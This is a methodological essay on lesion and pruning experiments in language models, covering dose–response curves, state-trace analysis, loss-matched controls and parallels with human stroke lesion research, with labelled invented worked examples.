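The greater harm from targeted lesions is better evidence, but it has the same weakness as other size-matched comparisons. A unit the model needs for all text will also matter for predicting transcripts of aphasic speech, so it will rank highly. Wang and colleagues report no perplexities for the lesioned models, so it is unclear whether the targeted lesions did more than cause greater general damage.

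It is also unclear why removing these units should produce aphasia. They are the units that mattered most while the model learned to imitate aphasic speech, so a model without them might be worse at imitating it. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two types of aphasia apart, and it assigned 80% to 95% of the further-trained models' outputs to the intended type, which shows that the further training worked. Running the classifier on the lesioned models at each dose would test whether removing the units produces aphasia.

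Some of the lesioned models' answers hint at a difference in kind. Asked "How are you today?", OLMoE answered only "Yes" after the 2% Broca lesion, and OLMo replied "You are not an AI model" after the 2% Wernicke lesion. But these answers come from a single prompt, and the Aphasia Quotient can't confirm the difference because it merges the four tests into one number. Reporting the four scores separately at each dose would be more informative.

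### Abilities that fail at different doses

Researchers who prune models to make them smaller have measured many dose–response curves, usually by removing the least important weights. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned two OPT and two LLaMA models in steps of 10%, with a method that adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. For each task, they found the largest share of weights that could be removed before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

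The models tolerated the least weight removal when they had to recall facts. The limit was 30% of the weights for one set of trivia questions and 40% for another. It rose to between 50% and 60% when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and to 70% when the passage gave a made-up answer that contradicted the real one, so that the model had to rely on the passage. The models could also lose 60% to 70% of their weights and still learn a simple classification rule from 32 examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning.

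Jin and colleagues also report perplexity at every step. Converting these values to increases in loss, in nats, shows how much general damage each dose did.

| Model | 40% removed | 60% removed | 70% removed | 80% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 1.37 | 8.16 |
| OPT-30B | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 1.18 | 5.95 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1.11 | 2.21 | 4.82 |
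| LLaMA-33B | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 4.10 |

Fact recall on the more fragile trivia set had already fallen at 40% pruning, when the loss had risen by less than 0.1 nats. This early drop could mean that pruning removes facts in particular, but it would also appear if fact recall were just a more sensitive test of a single general competence.

Evidence from Jin and colleagues favours the second explanation. They compared separately trained, unpruned OPT models of different sizes and found the same pattern. Fact recall fell by more than 5% from the 30-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion one, while answering from a passage held up even at 6.7 billion. Since fact recall also declines first in smaller models without a lesion, the order probably reflects the tasks' demands more than which weights the pruning removed.

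Later studies disagree about the order in which other abilities fail. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, pruned whole attention heads and feed-forward neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Instruction following declined first; its score fell from 0.74 to 0.41 after 30% pruning. Knowledge and reasoning declined more slowly, keeping over half their original accuracy at 50% pruning, and language modelling was preserved longest.

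*Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) found nearly the reverse in Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Narrowing the feed-forward blocks harmed arithmetic and language modelling but raised instruction-following scores, at best to about 175% of the original. A percentage like this can exaggerate a small gain if the original score was low. Still, if instruction-following were simply a more sensitive test of general competence than the other tests, it should not improve while other abilities decline. The two studies used different models and importance scores, so a direct test would apply both pruning methods to one model.

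The form of a test also affects when an ability seems to fail. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) found that pruning barely lowered scores on a multiple-choice test of common sense but sharply lowered them in arithmetic, where the model has to write out a solution. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a pruned model asked when the Azores were discovered replied "the 15th century" instead of "Around 1427". The test counted this as wrong, although 1427 is in the fifteenth century. The first token of the expected answer still ranked third among the model's predictions, and the model picked the right date from a list. Jin and colleagues counted only exact matches, so some of the facts their models seemed to lose may have survived.

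### Plotting the outcome against competence

The share of weights removed is a poor measure of general damage. Removing 60% of LLaMA-13B's weights raised its loss by 0.42 nats, whereas removing the top-scoring 1% from LLaMA2-7B left it worse than uniform guessing. If one lesion does more harm than another at the same dose, the two may differ only in how much general damage they cause.

A better plot shows each lesioned model as one point, with its rise in loss on the horizontal axis and the outcome, such as brain predictivity, on the vertical axis. The dose is on neither axis, and varying it only spreads the points out.

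If targeted and random lesions fall on the same curve, a model's loss predicts its outcome regardless of which weights the lesion removed, and lost competence is a sufficient explanation. If the targeted lesions fall below the random ones, they have lowered the outcome by more than the model's loss predicts, so they must have damaged something else as well.

A single series of core lesions can't show whether the core contains anything special. As the dose rises, brain predictivity and competence will probably both fall, and the points will form a single curve either way. The series that Cui and colleagues propose would therefore need a second series of random lesions, large enough to cover the same range of loss. For French listeners, the loss should be measured on French text.

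Jin and colleagues came close to this design when they pruned only the attention matrices of LLaMA-13B in one series and only the feed-forward matrices in another. At 60% pruning, feed-forward pruning lowered accuracy on trivia questions by 14% more than attention pruning did, while the two had similar effects on in-context learning. This looks like evidence that feed-forward blocks store facts.

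However, LLaMA's feed-forward blocks contain about twice as many weights as its attention blocks, so pruning the same percentage of each removed about twice as many feed-forward weights. In-context learning also tolerates pruning of about 60% of the whole model, so the extra damage may not affect it measurably. Plotting trivia accuracy against loss for both attention pruning and feed-forward pruning would show whether feed-forward pruning harms recall beyond its effect on general competence.

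### State-trace analysis

Psychologists have a formal version of this plot, called a state-trace plot, which shows how two measures vary together across experimental conditions (*In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*). Newell and Dunn (2008), in *Dimensions in data*, argued for using it more widely to avoid flaws in the usual reasoning from dissociations. According to *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, a dissociation is neither necessary nor sufficient for concluding that more than one underlying variable is involved.

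Suppose a single quantity z determines both measures:

competence = f(z)

outcome = g(z)

The functions f and g may have any shape, as long as neither decreases when z increases. If one lesioned model has higher competence than another, it must have a higher z, so its outcome can't be lower. If any pair of models violates this, a single quantity z can't determine both competence and outcome. This test extends the strict double dissociation to every pair of points. Unlike the sum of direct and indirect effects in mediation analysis, it doesn't require linear relationships.

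The numbers below are invented. A researcher has two ranked sets of weights, A and B, and compares them with random lesions.

| Lesion | Share of weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Brain predictivity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 0.3 | 95% |
| Random | 30% | 1.0 | 80% |
| Random | 50% | 2.5 | 60% |
| Random | 70% | 6.0 | 42% |
| Set A | 0.1% | 0.6 | 88% |
| Set A | 0.3% | 1.6 | 70% |
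| Set A | 1% | 4.0 | 50% |
| Set B | 0.1% | 0.2 | 82% |
| Set B | 0.3% | 0.8 | 66% |
| Set B | 1% | 2.0 | 52% |

Both sets of weights, A and B, appear to matter more than random weights when brain predictivity is plotted against dose. A lesion of 1% of the weights leaves about half the brain predictivity whether it targets A or B, while a random lesion of 10% leaves 95%. A size-matched control would therefore not distinguish A from B.

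When the random lesions and the set A lesions are sorted together by how much they raise loss, brain predictivity falls at every step, from 95% to 88%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 42%. Set A no longer stands out once loss is taken into account, and reduced competence is enough to explain the effect of its lesions.

Set B is an exception to the rule. Its 0.3% lesion raised the loss by 0.8 nats and left 66% of brain predictivity. The 30% random lesion raised the loss by 1.0 nats but left 80%. Linear interpolation between the neighbouring points, 88% at 0.6 nats and 80% at 1.0, gives an expected 84% at 0.8 nats. Lesioning set B therefore reduced brain predictivity by about 18 percentage points more than the rise in loss would predict.

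Measurements are noisy, so two nearby points can appear in the wrong order by chance. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* cites both frequentist and Bayesian tests for this. With brain data, every lesioned model predicts the same recordings, so a researcher can compare two lesions within each listener, which cancels out differences between listeners.

### Reading one curve or two

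A single curve doesn't prove that the lesions damaged only one ability. If every lesion damages grammar and vocabulary in the same proportion, the results will still fall on one curve. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings*, a study of face recognition, explains that several underlying variables can produce a single curve when they depend on each other in this way, and suggests repeating the analysis with a different experimental factor. In a lesion study, that could mean also lesioning a set of weights chosen by another method.

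Separate curves can also have more than one explanation. *State-trace analysis: dissociable processes in a connectionist network?* reports simulations in which one simple type of network produced several curves when only its learning rate changed. Two kinds of general damage might also produce separate curves. For example, damage confined to a model's output step would raise perplexity without changing brain predictivity. Conversely, a lesion that makes an outlier dimension fluctuate wildly could harm the brain regression more than the model's predictions.

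So random zeroing alone is too narrow a baseline. A better one would include several kinds of untargeted damage, such as added noise and the removal of random rows and columns, to show how widely their curves differ. A targeted lesion would stand out only if its curve fell outside this range.

The method also assumes that more competence never makes the outcome worse. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* notes that a reversal may mean this assumption is false. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026), a study of pruned models that control household devices, suggests how that could happen. It reports that heavily pruned models can start to refuse too many requests. This should help them on requests that are impossible to carry out, where refusing is correct. Accuracy on feasible requests did fall faster than on infeasible ones, even though the intact models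 were about equally good at both.

### Cliffs, shifting ranks and floors

The informative part of the curve lies between a model that works well and one that doesn't work at all, and many lesions skip it. OPT-13B's loss rose by 1.37 nats after 80% pruning and by 8.16 after 90%, which brought the model close to uniform guessing, so pruning in steps of 10% produces no model in between. Early studies of rats had a similar problem. In several of them, as Lashley and Wiley recount, performance seemed to drop sharply once a lesion exceeded 15% to 20% of the cortex, but none had enough animals to distinguish a real threshold from a smooth curve that gets steeper.

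An experimenter with a language model can simply make more lesions and choose each new dose by looking at the loss. If there is a gap between 80% and 90%, the next lesion should remove 85%. When a single weight causes the collapse, one can weaken it instead of removing it:

lesioned weight = (1 − s) × original weight

Here s runs from 0 (intact) to 1 (zeroed). If the loss changes continuously with s, every loss between the two endpoints occurs at some value of s, so different lesions can also be tuned to the same loss. For the core lesion, the doses should start far below 1%, because Datta and colleagues caused a near-total collapse in accuracy by altering about half a millionth of a model's weights. Doses that grow by a constant factor, such as three or ten, would cover this range with few lesions.

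The importance ranking of a model's parts can change as pruning removes weights. Salim and colleagues scored the parts of their models before and after pruning and compared the rankings of those that remained. The rank correlation was 0.95 to 0.98 after 10% pruning but only 0.69 to 0.77 after 50%. Parts at the very top and bottom mostly stayed there, while those in the middle moved the most. This suggests that rankings may hold up under small core lesions, but the evidence is limited because Salim and colleagues removed the least important parts. Removing the most important ones could change the ranking much sooner.

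An experimenter can keep the ranking from the intact model or re-rank the remaining weights after each step. The original ranking is easier to interpret, because each lesion then contains all the smaller ones. Re-ranking tracks the weights the damaged model depends on, but a model near collapse may depend on quite different weights from the intact one. Even with a fixed ranking, larger lesions can differ from smaller ones in kind as well as size. If the first thousand weights feed the outlier dimensions and the next million don't, the curve covers two different kinds of lesion.

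Targeted and random lesions look alike again at the highest doses, even if they differed at milder ones, because an outcome that has reached its floor can't fall further. This may also explain why the Broca and Wernicke curves converge in OLMo, since both lesions may have brought the model close to the lowest possible score. Wang and colleagues instead take the convergence as a sign that the functions overlap in a dense model.

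Cui and colleagues' core lesion is probably in this region too. It left the model's loss above that of uniform guessing and its brain predictivity near the level of an untrained network. At that dose, even comparison with a random lesion that produced the same loss might reveal little about the core. The comparison would be more useful at a loss increase of one or two nats, where the model is clearly impaired but both measures can still get worse.

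## Lesions matched on performance

A dose–response experiment compares lesions across a range of general damage, whereas a performance-matched experiment compares many different lesions that all cause the same amount. If a targeted lesion and a random one leave the model with the same loss, a difference in loss can't explain why one lesioned model predicts brain activity worse than the other.

Random lesions seldom match the effect on performance of a targeted lesion of equal size. In a control experiment with a small Gemma model, Roll and colleagues zeroed one type of attention matrix across 13 layers, and the model's answers shrank to about a tenth of their usual length. Random lesions that removed the same share of weights left the length almost unchanged.

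### Tuning lesions to the same loss

An experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a target loss at which the model is clearly impaired but still works. For an intact model with a loss of 2.0 nats, 3.0 nats might do.
2. Rank the weights by the score under study and remove a growing share from the top until the loss reaches the target.
3. Put the weights in random order and remove a growing share until the loss reaches the same target. Repeat this with many random orders.
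4. Do the same with at least one rival ranking, such as weights that matter most for computer code.
5. Measure every lesioned model's loss on text that played no part in the tuning, and check that the losses agree within a margin fixed in advance.
6. Only then fit the brain regressions and compare the scores.

The tuning is a simple search. If removing 30% of the weights in some random order gives a loss of 2.6 nats, removing 40% gives 3.4, and the target lies between them, the next attempt removes 35%. Each attempt halves the interval, so ten attempts narrow it about a thousandfold.

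Sometimes the loss jumps past the target because the next weight removed is a super weight. The experimenter can then weaken that weight gradually, as in a dose–response series, or add noise to the weights and tune the amount. Removing whole layers is usually too coarse. When Borobia and colleagues removed six random layers from an ordinary transformer, its perplexity rose by a factor of 640,763, an increase of 13.4 nats in loss.

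Discarding every random lesion that misses the target loss would be easier, but it would tend to remove the lesions that hit a critical weight, so the rest would no longer be a fair sample of random lesions. *DV-Lens* (2026) also discards poor matches, but it matches on size instead of loss. It compares targeted changes to a model's weights with random changes of the same overall size, and drops any pair whose sizes differ by more than 2.5%. Experimenters who discard lesions to match on loss should at least report how many.

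### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An intact model has a loss of 2.0 nats on the French audiobook's text, and its embeddings predict French listeners' brain activity with an average correlation of 0.100. The experimenter tunes one targeted lesion and 99 random ones so that each raises the model's loss to 3.0 nats.

| Model | Loss (nats) | Brain predictivity | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
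| Intact | 2.0 | 0.100 | |
| Random lesions, average | 3.0 | 0.082 | 0.018 |
| Targeted lesion | 3.0 | 0.060 | 0.040 |

The drop after the targeted lesion has two parts:

total drop = 0.100 − 0.060 = 0.040

drop that goes with equal loss of competence = 0.100 − 0.082 = 0.018

extra drop = 0.082 − 0.060 = 0.022

A random lesion that does as much general damage would account for 45% of the drop, and the other 55% needs another explanation. An experimenter who compared the lesioned model only with the intact one would have attributed the whole drop to the targeted weights.

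This calculation compares both kinds of lesion at the same loss, so it doesn't assume that brain predictivity falls linearly as loss rises. But the result applies only to that loss. At 8 nats, both lesions might reduce brain predictivity to its floor, and there would be no extra drop. Repeating the comparison at 2.5 and 4.0 nats would show how much the extra drop depends on the target loss.

*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) computes a similar difference and calls it "excess damage". The study zeroed features of multimodal models that were aligned with brain activity, and compared the effect with that of zeroing other features that were active about as often and as strongly. This is a closer match than only using the same number of features. But two sets with similar activity can still differ in how much the model's overall performance depends on them, so some of the excess damage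 could be general damage.

The study also kept the brain regression fixed after the lesion, so even swapping two coordinates would have counted as damage. A matched experiment should handle the regression the same way for targeted and random lesions. Fitting a new regression to each lesioned model is better if the claim is about lost information.

### How close a match, and how many draws

Two lesions will never have exactly the same loss, so the experimenter has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Merlin and Toneva relied on a non-significant difference, which is weak evidence because a test with little data rarely detects a difference. If the estimated difference is 0.1 nats with a confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.3, it isn't significant, but the true difference could be as large as 0.3.

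An equivalence test assumes that the lesions differ in their effect on performance unless the data show otherwise. The experimenter chooses the largest difference that would be harmless, and accepts the match only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) uses a partial version of this approach. To confirm that an ablation does not affect well-formed sentences, it requires the change in the model's preferences to be within a small threshold and not significantly different from the change after a random ablation.

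The random lesions can be used to choose a sensible margin. In the worked example, brain predictivity fell by 0.018 as the loss rose by 1.0 nat. A mismatch of 0.05 nats would change it by about 0.001, which is negligible compared with an extra drop of 0.022. Even if the curve were four times as steep near 3.0 nats, the mismatch would account for less than 0.004.

The number of random lesions limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used a standard formula:

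p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of random draws and k is the number that did at least as much harm as the targeted lesion. If none of 19 draws did as much harm, p is 0.05. The smallest possible p is 0.01 with 99 draws and 0.001 with 1,000.

Huang's own results show why control lesions need to be matched on damage as well as on the number of heads removed. Huang removed GPT-2-small's 144 attention heads one at a time and selected the five whose removal most harmed performance on copying a word from earlier in the text. On new examples, removing one of these five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random draws of either kind had as large an effect as the selected heads.

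But lesioning the selected heads also harmed arithmetic. Huang subtracted the harm to arithmetic from the harm to copying, which left 0.139 nats for the selected heads and 0.011 for random ones (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun, the difference for the selected heads fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). Lesioning them had clearly harmed copying more than lesioning controls matched on number and layer, but the evidence that they were specific to copying was weak. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the same test did favour specificity (p = 0.001).

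Huang could use 1,000 draws because each one only reselected from 144 effects already measured. A performance-matched lesion needs its own tuning run, embeddings and brain regressions, so 99 or 199 draws may be more realistic. More draws also don't reduce uncertainty about whether the result holds across people. All the lesioned models predict brain responses from the same 28 French listeners, so the experimenter should compute the extra drop for each listener and test whether it is consistent across them.

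### Which text should measure the loss

Cui and colleagues measured perplexity on English Wikipedia text, while their listeners heard a children's story in English, Chinese or French. Two lesions could raise the loss equally on Wikipedia but very differently on the story. Suppose a French lesion and a random lesion both raise the loss on Wikipedia by 0.1 nats, but on the French story the French lesion raises it by 1.0 nat and the random one by 0.1. If an experimenter matched them on Wikipedia, the French lesion would lower French listeners' scores more. This would look like an effect beyond competence, even though the French lesion raised the loss on the French story ten times as much.

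The best measure for matching lesions is therefore the model's loss on the text the listeners heard, with the same preceding context as in the brain analysis. Merlin and Toneva did this, measuring language modelling and brain predictivity on the same held-out passages. AlKhamissi and colleagues instead measured perplexity on 1,000 English web documents, which is enough to follow a model's general progress in training but too indirect for matching lesions.

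A core lesion affects several languages, and random lesions of a single size can't bring the losses on French, Chinese and English text to their separate targets at once. Each listener heard only one language, so the experimenter can tune a separate set of random lesions for each group of listeners, using the text in their language. This also avoids comparing nats per token across languages.

The stimulus text, *The Little Prince*, is so famous that a large model may have memorised parts of it. A lesion that damaged only this memory would raise the loss on the story without making the model worse at French. Testing the lesioned models on a second text in a similar style, published after the model's training, would reveal the problem. If the lesions match on both texts, memorisation is unlikely to matter.

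Loss can also misrepresent how much information a lesion removes from the embeddings. A lesion that only rotated them would ruin the predictions of the model's unchanged output layer, but not those of a brain regression fitted after the lesion. A random lesion tuned to the same loss might destroy far more information, so the rotated model would seem much more resistant to damage by comparison.

One remedy is to train a new output layer for each lesioned model and use its loss as a second measure of performance. Schrimpf and colleagues' method, which trains a linear classifier to predict the next word from the embeddings, would work. It would also remove the part of the loss that comes from misplaced confidence, which affects perplexity but not the brain regression.

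### What to compare the lesion with

Random lesions are the obvious comparison, but if they are matched to targeted lesions on loss, they can't also be matched on size. A random lesion might have to remove a large share of the weights to raise the loss as much as a targeted lesion that removes far less than 1% of them. For the same rise in loss, thinly spread and concentrated damage may lower brain predictivity by different amounts.

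A control lesion can match the original more closely if it also targets specific weights. For example, the experimenter could use the same method to score weights on computer code, then remove the highest-scoring ones. The two lesions would probably be similar in size and concentration. But the control lesion may also remove features that help predict brain activity, in which case the comparison would show only that one set of weights matters more than the other.

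An early training checkpoint has no lesion, so it has none of the artefacts of zeroing, such as missing constants that later layers depend on. But what it hasn't yet learned may differ from what a lesion destroys. Its performance must also match the lesioned model's very closely, because AlKhamissi and colleagues found that brain predictivity rises steeply during part of early training. The developers of the six models in the brain-alignment study don't seem to have released early checkpoints, so this comparison would need a model such as Pythia or OLMo.

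Smaller models of the same family are fully trained and undamaged too, but their embeddings have fewer coordinates, so the brain regression has fewer features to predict from. Selecting the same number of units from each model, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did, reduces this problem. A family may also lack a model with a loss high enough to match a lesion that adds one nat.

| Comparison at equal loss | Main advantage | What stays unmatched |
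|---|---|---|
| Random lesion | Easy to repeat many times | Number of weights removed, spread of the damage |
| Rival targeted lesion | Similar size and concentration | Other features the rival removes |
| Early checkpoint | No artefacts of zeroing | Features not yet learned, as opposed to lost |
| Smaller model | Fully trained, no artefacts of zeroing | Width, depth, number of coordinates |

Each comparison in the table has a different flaw. If a model with a targeted lesion predicted brain activity worse than all four comparisons at the same loss, it would be hard to attribute the result to any one of these flaws.

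### Experiments that come close

Nobody seems to have published this experiment with brain predictivity as the outcome. Searches of arXiv for perplexity-matched, loss-matched and damage-matched lesions return no examples, although one could exist under another name or in a neuroscience journal.

Cui and colleagues cite two works when they propose the control, but neither seems to provide a template for it. *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to find sentences that raise or lower activity in people's brains, so it varies the sentences, not the model's parameters. The other, by Ravfogel and colleagues, introduces nullspace projection, which removes a property from a model's embeddings without changing its parameters.

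The experiment most similar to a performance-matched lesion study is Merlin and Toneva's, which lowered brain predictivity by further training instead of a lesion. They compared only pairs of models that were similar in language modelling but differed in brain predictivity. A lesion study could also require similar language modelling performance, preferably with an equivalence margin. But it couldn't keep only the lesions that lowered brain predictivity, because brain predictivity would be its outcome and the selection would guarantee the result.

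Another way to hold competence constant is to avoid damaging it. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studied how a model's earlier yes-or-no answers influence its later ones. In 19 instruction-tuned models, removing one direction from the hidden states at every token eliminated nearly all of this influence but also raised perplexity, by amounts that varied between models. Removing the direction at every token except the first reduced the influence just as much, while raising perplexity by no more than 1.3% in 18 models and by 10% in the other.

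Most of the general damage therefore came from disturbing the first token, which serves as an attention sink, and was unrelated to the effect under study. A core lesion may cause similar avoidable damage. Before matching lesions, Cui and colleagues could exclude the weights that produce massive activations from the core lesion and measure how much the loss falls.

Some lesions do so little general damage that matching is hardly necessary. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Performance fell about 40 times as much on a set of school maths problems as on general tests, and about 60 times as much on plain arithmetic. Replacing the heads' output with its average gave similar results. Here, a model with a random lesion matched on general performance would be close to the intact model, so comparing the lesioned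 model with either one would give nearly the same answer.

### Adjusting for loss afterwards

Instead of tuning lesions to the same loss, a researcher could make lesions of any severity and correct for the differences with a regression:

brain predictivity = a + b × loss + c × targeted

The variable "targeted" is 1 for targeted lesions and 0 for random ones, so c estimates how much more a targeted lesion lowers brain predictivity than a random one at the same loss. This approach uses every lesion from a dose–response series and requires no tuning.

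But the correction is only as accurate as the assumed relationship between loss and brain predictivity. Suppose the random lesions all lie between 2 and 3 nats, where brain predictivity falls by 0.018 per nat, and the only targeted lesion is at 15 nats. Extending the straight line from 0.100 at 2 nats gives an expected correlation of −0.134. If the targeted lesion left a correlation of 0.040, it would appear to have protected brain predictivity by 0.174. The real curve must flatten long before 15 nats, but there are no lesions between 3 and 15 nats to show where.

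Using perplexity instead of loss would make this worse. On a scale that extends to 3.8 million, perplexities of 7 and 20 are almost the same point, so a single severely damaged model would determine the slope.

Matching avoids the problem because it compares only real models with the same loss. If the researcher can't make a random lesion that raises the loss to 15 nats, the missing control is obvious, whereas a regression will produce an estimate anyway. When targeted and random lesions cover the same range of losses and the regression allows for a curve, the two approaches should largely agree.

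### Matching in studies of people

Psychologists have used matching to separate poor learning from fast forgetting. People with amnesia remember less than healthy people a week after seeing a set of pictures, but they may have learned less. In the late 1970s, Felicia Huppert and Malcolm Piercy gave patients more time to look at each picture, so that after ten minutes they recognised the pictures about as well as healthy people. Over the following week, patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, forgot at about the normal rate.

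Huppert and Piercy matched their groups by helping the patients, whereas a lesion experiment matches its models by damaging the control. The reasoning and the main weakness are the same. Equal scores after ten minutes don't prove that the two groups formed the same kind of memory, just as equal losses don't prove that two models kept the same abilities.

Researchers who study strokes can't choose the damage, so they usually rely on statistical adjustment. Lesion mapping uses the location of patients' brain damage to infer which areas an ability needs, as Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) explain in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*. Larger lesions tend to cause worse deficits, so an area that large strokes often damage can appear to matter for almost every ability. Many studies therefore correct for lesion volume. *Are visual working memory and episodic memory distinct processes?*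 removes the effect of volume from both the behavioural scores and the lesion maps, as DeMarco and Turkeltaub recommend.

Correcting for lesion volume can change the results a great deal or very little. In *Capturing multidimensionality in stroke aphasia*, lesion volume correlated with overall aphasia severity at −0.545, but less strongly with separate scores for speech sounds (−0.325) and meaning (−0.260). Adding volume to the analysis didn't change which brain areas were associated with those separate scores. In *Using principal component analysis to capture individual differences*, adding volume weakened the results for every measure of fluent speech, and only the average length of patients' utterances was still significantly associated with particular areas.

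A result that disappears after a correction may still be true. *Relative contributions of lesion location and lesion size* reports that removing the effect of lesion size from the behavioural scores eliminated the link between location and both picture naming and overall severity. This was expected, because lesion size predicted those deficits well. But the correction also removed much of the effect of location on other deficits, which suggests that it was too strict, although location still mattered for producing and recognising speech.

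*Stroke lesion size* points out that lesion size correlates highly with damage to certain regions, so the map of the damage already contains some of the information about size. Removing everything that correlates with size therefore also removes some of the effect of those regions. Sperber (2022), in *The strange role of brain lesion size in cognitive neuropsychology*, argues that controlling for lesion size is not a valid form of covariate control.

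In language models, lesion volume corresponds to the number of weights removed, which an experimenter can vary at will. Loss corresponds more closely to the overall severity of a patient's aphasia. Correcting for severity would be even more likely to remove real effects, because severity itself results from damage to particular areas.

### When matching removes the effect itself

The same risk is the main objection to performance-matched lesions. Suppose a model's representation of sentence structure helps predict both the next word and brain responses. A lesion that removes only this representation raises the loss by 1 nat and lowers brain predictivity by 0.040. Random lesions that raise the loss by the same amount slightly damage all the model's representations, including those of sentence structure and word meaning, and also lower brain predictivity by 0.040. The targeted lesion therefore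 shows no extra drop, even though the representation it removed contributed to brain predictivity.

The premise is plausible. Merlin and Toneva's misaligned models tended to do worse on linguistic tests, while the models they trained to predict the brain better outperformed the controls on the same tests in every setting. Much of what helps to predict the brain therefore seems to help with language too.

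Defenders of matching can reply that it answers a narrower question. *Neuroanatomy of post-stroke depression* describes the correction for lesion volume as testing whether a symptom is more strongly related to damage in one area than to damage elsewhere, not just whether the symptom is associated with damage in that area. Likewise, a matched lesion tests whether brain predictivity depends on certain weights more than their importance for predicting text would suggest. An extra drop of zero means that it doesn't, but the weights may still contribute to brain predictivity, so researchers should report the total drop alongside the extra one.

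The extra drop understates the feature's contribution if the random lesions also damage the feature. But it isn't a lower bound, because it overstates the contribution if the targeted lesion also disrupts the brain regression for reasons unrelated to the feature.

Comparing two targeted lesions with different predicted effects could answer much of the objection. An experimenter could tune one lesion aimed at sentence structure and another aimed at word meaning to the same loss, and predict in advance in which brain areas each should reduce the model's fit more. If the structure lesion reduced the fit more in one area and the meaning lesion reduced it more in another, the result would be a double dissociation. Overall loss couldn't explain this difference, even if both features helped the model predict text, because it would be the same for both lesions.

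Matching on loss can also control for too little. An extra drop in brain predictivity might come from a broad decline in linguistic ability that loss doesn't capture, like the one in Merlin and Toneva's misaligned models. Matching on grammar tests as well would rule out that explanation, but it would also remove more of any effect of grammar itself. A study therefore has to hold grammar constant to claim that a particular set of weights matters beyond grammar, but shouldn't do so if the claim is that grammar matters for predicting the brain.

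The objection is especially strong for the core lesion, because matching would hold constant the property Cui and colleagues used to choose its weights. Finding no extra drop would still be informative, because it would fit their claim that the features that predict the brain are tied to computations central to representing language, but would count against the idea that the lesion selectively removed something relevant to the brain.
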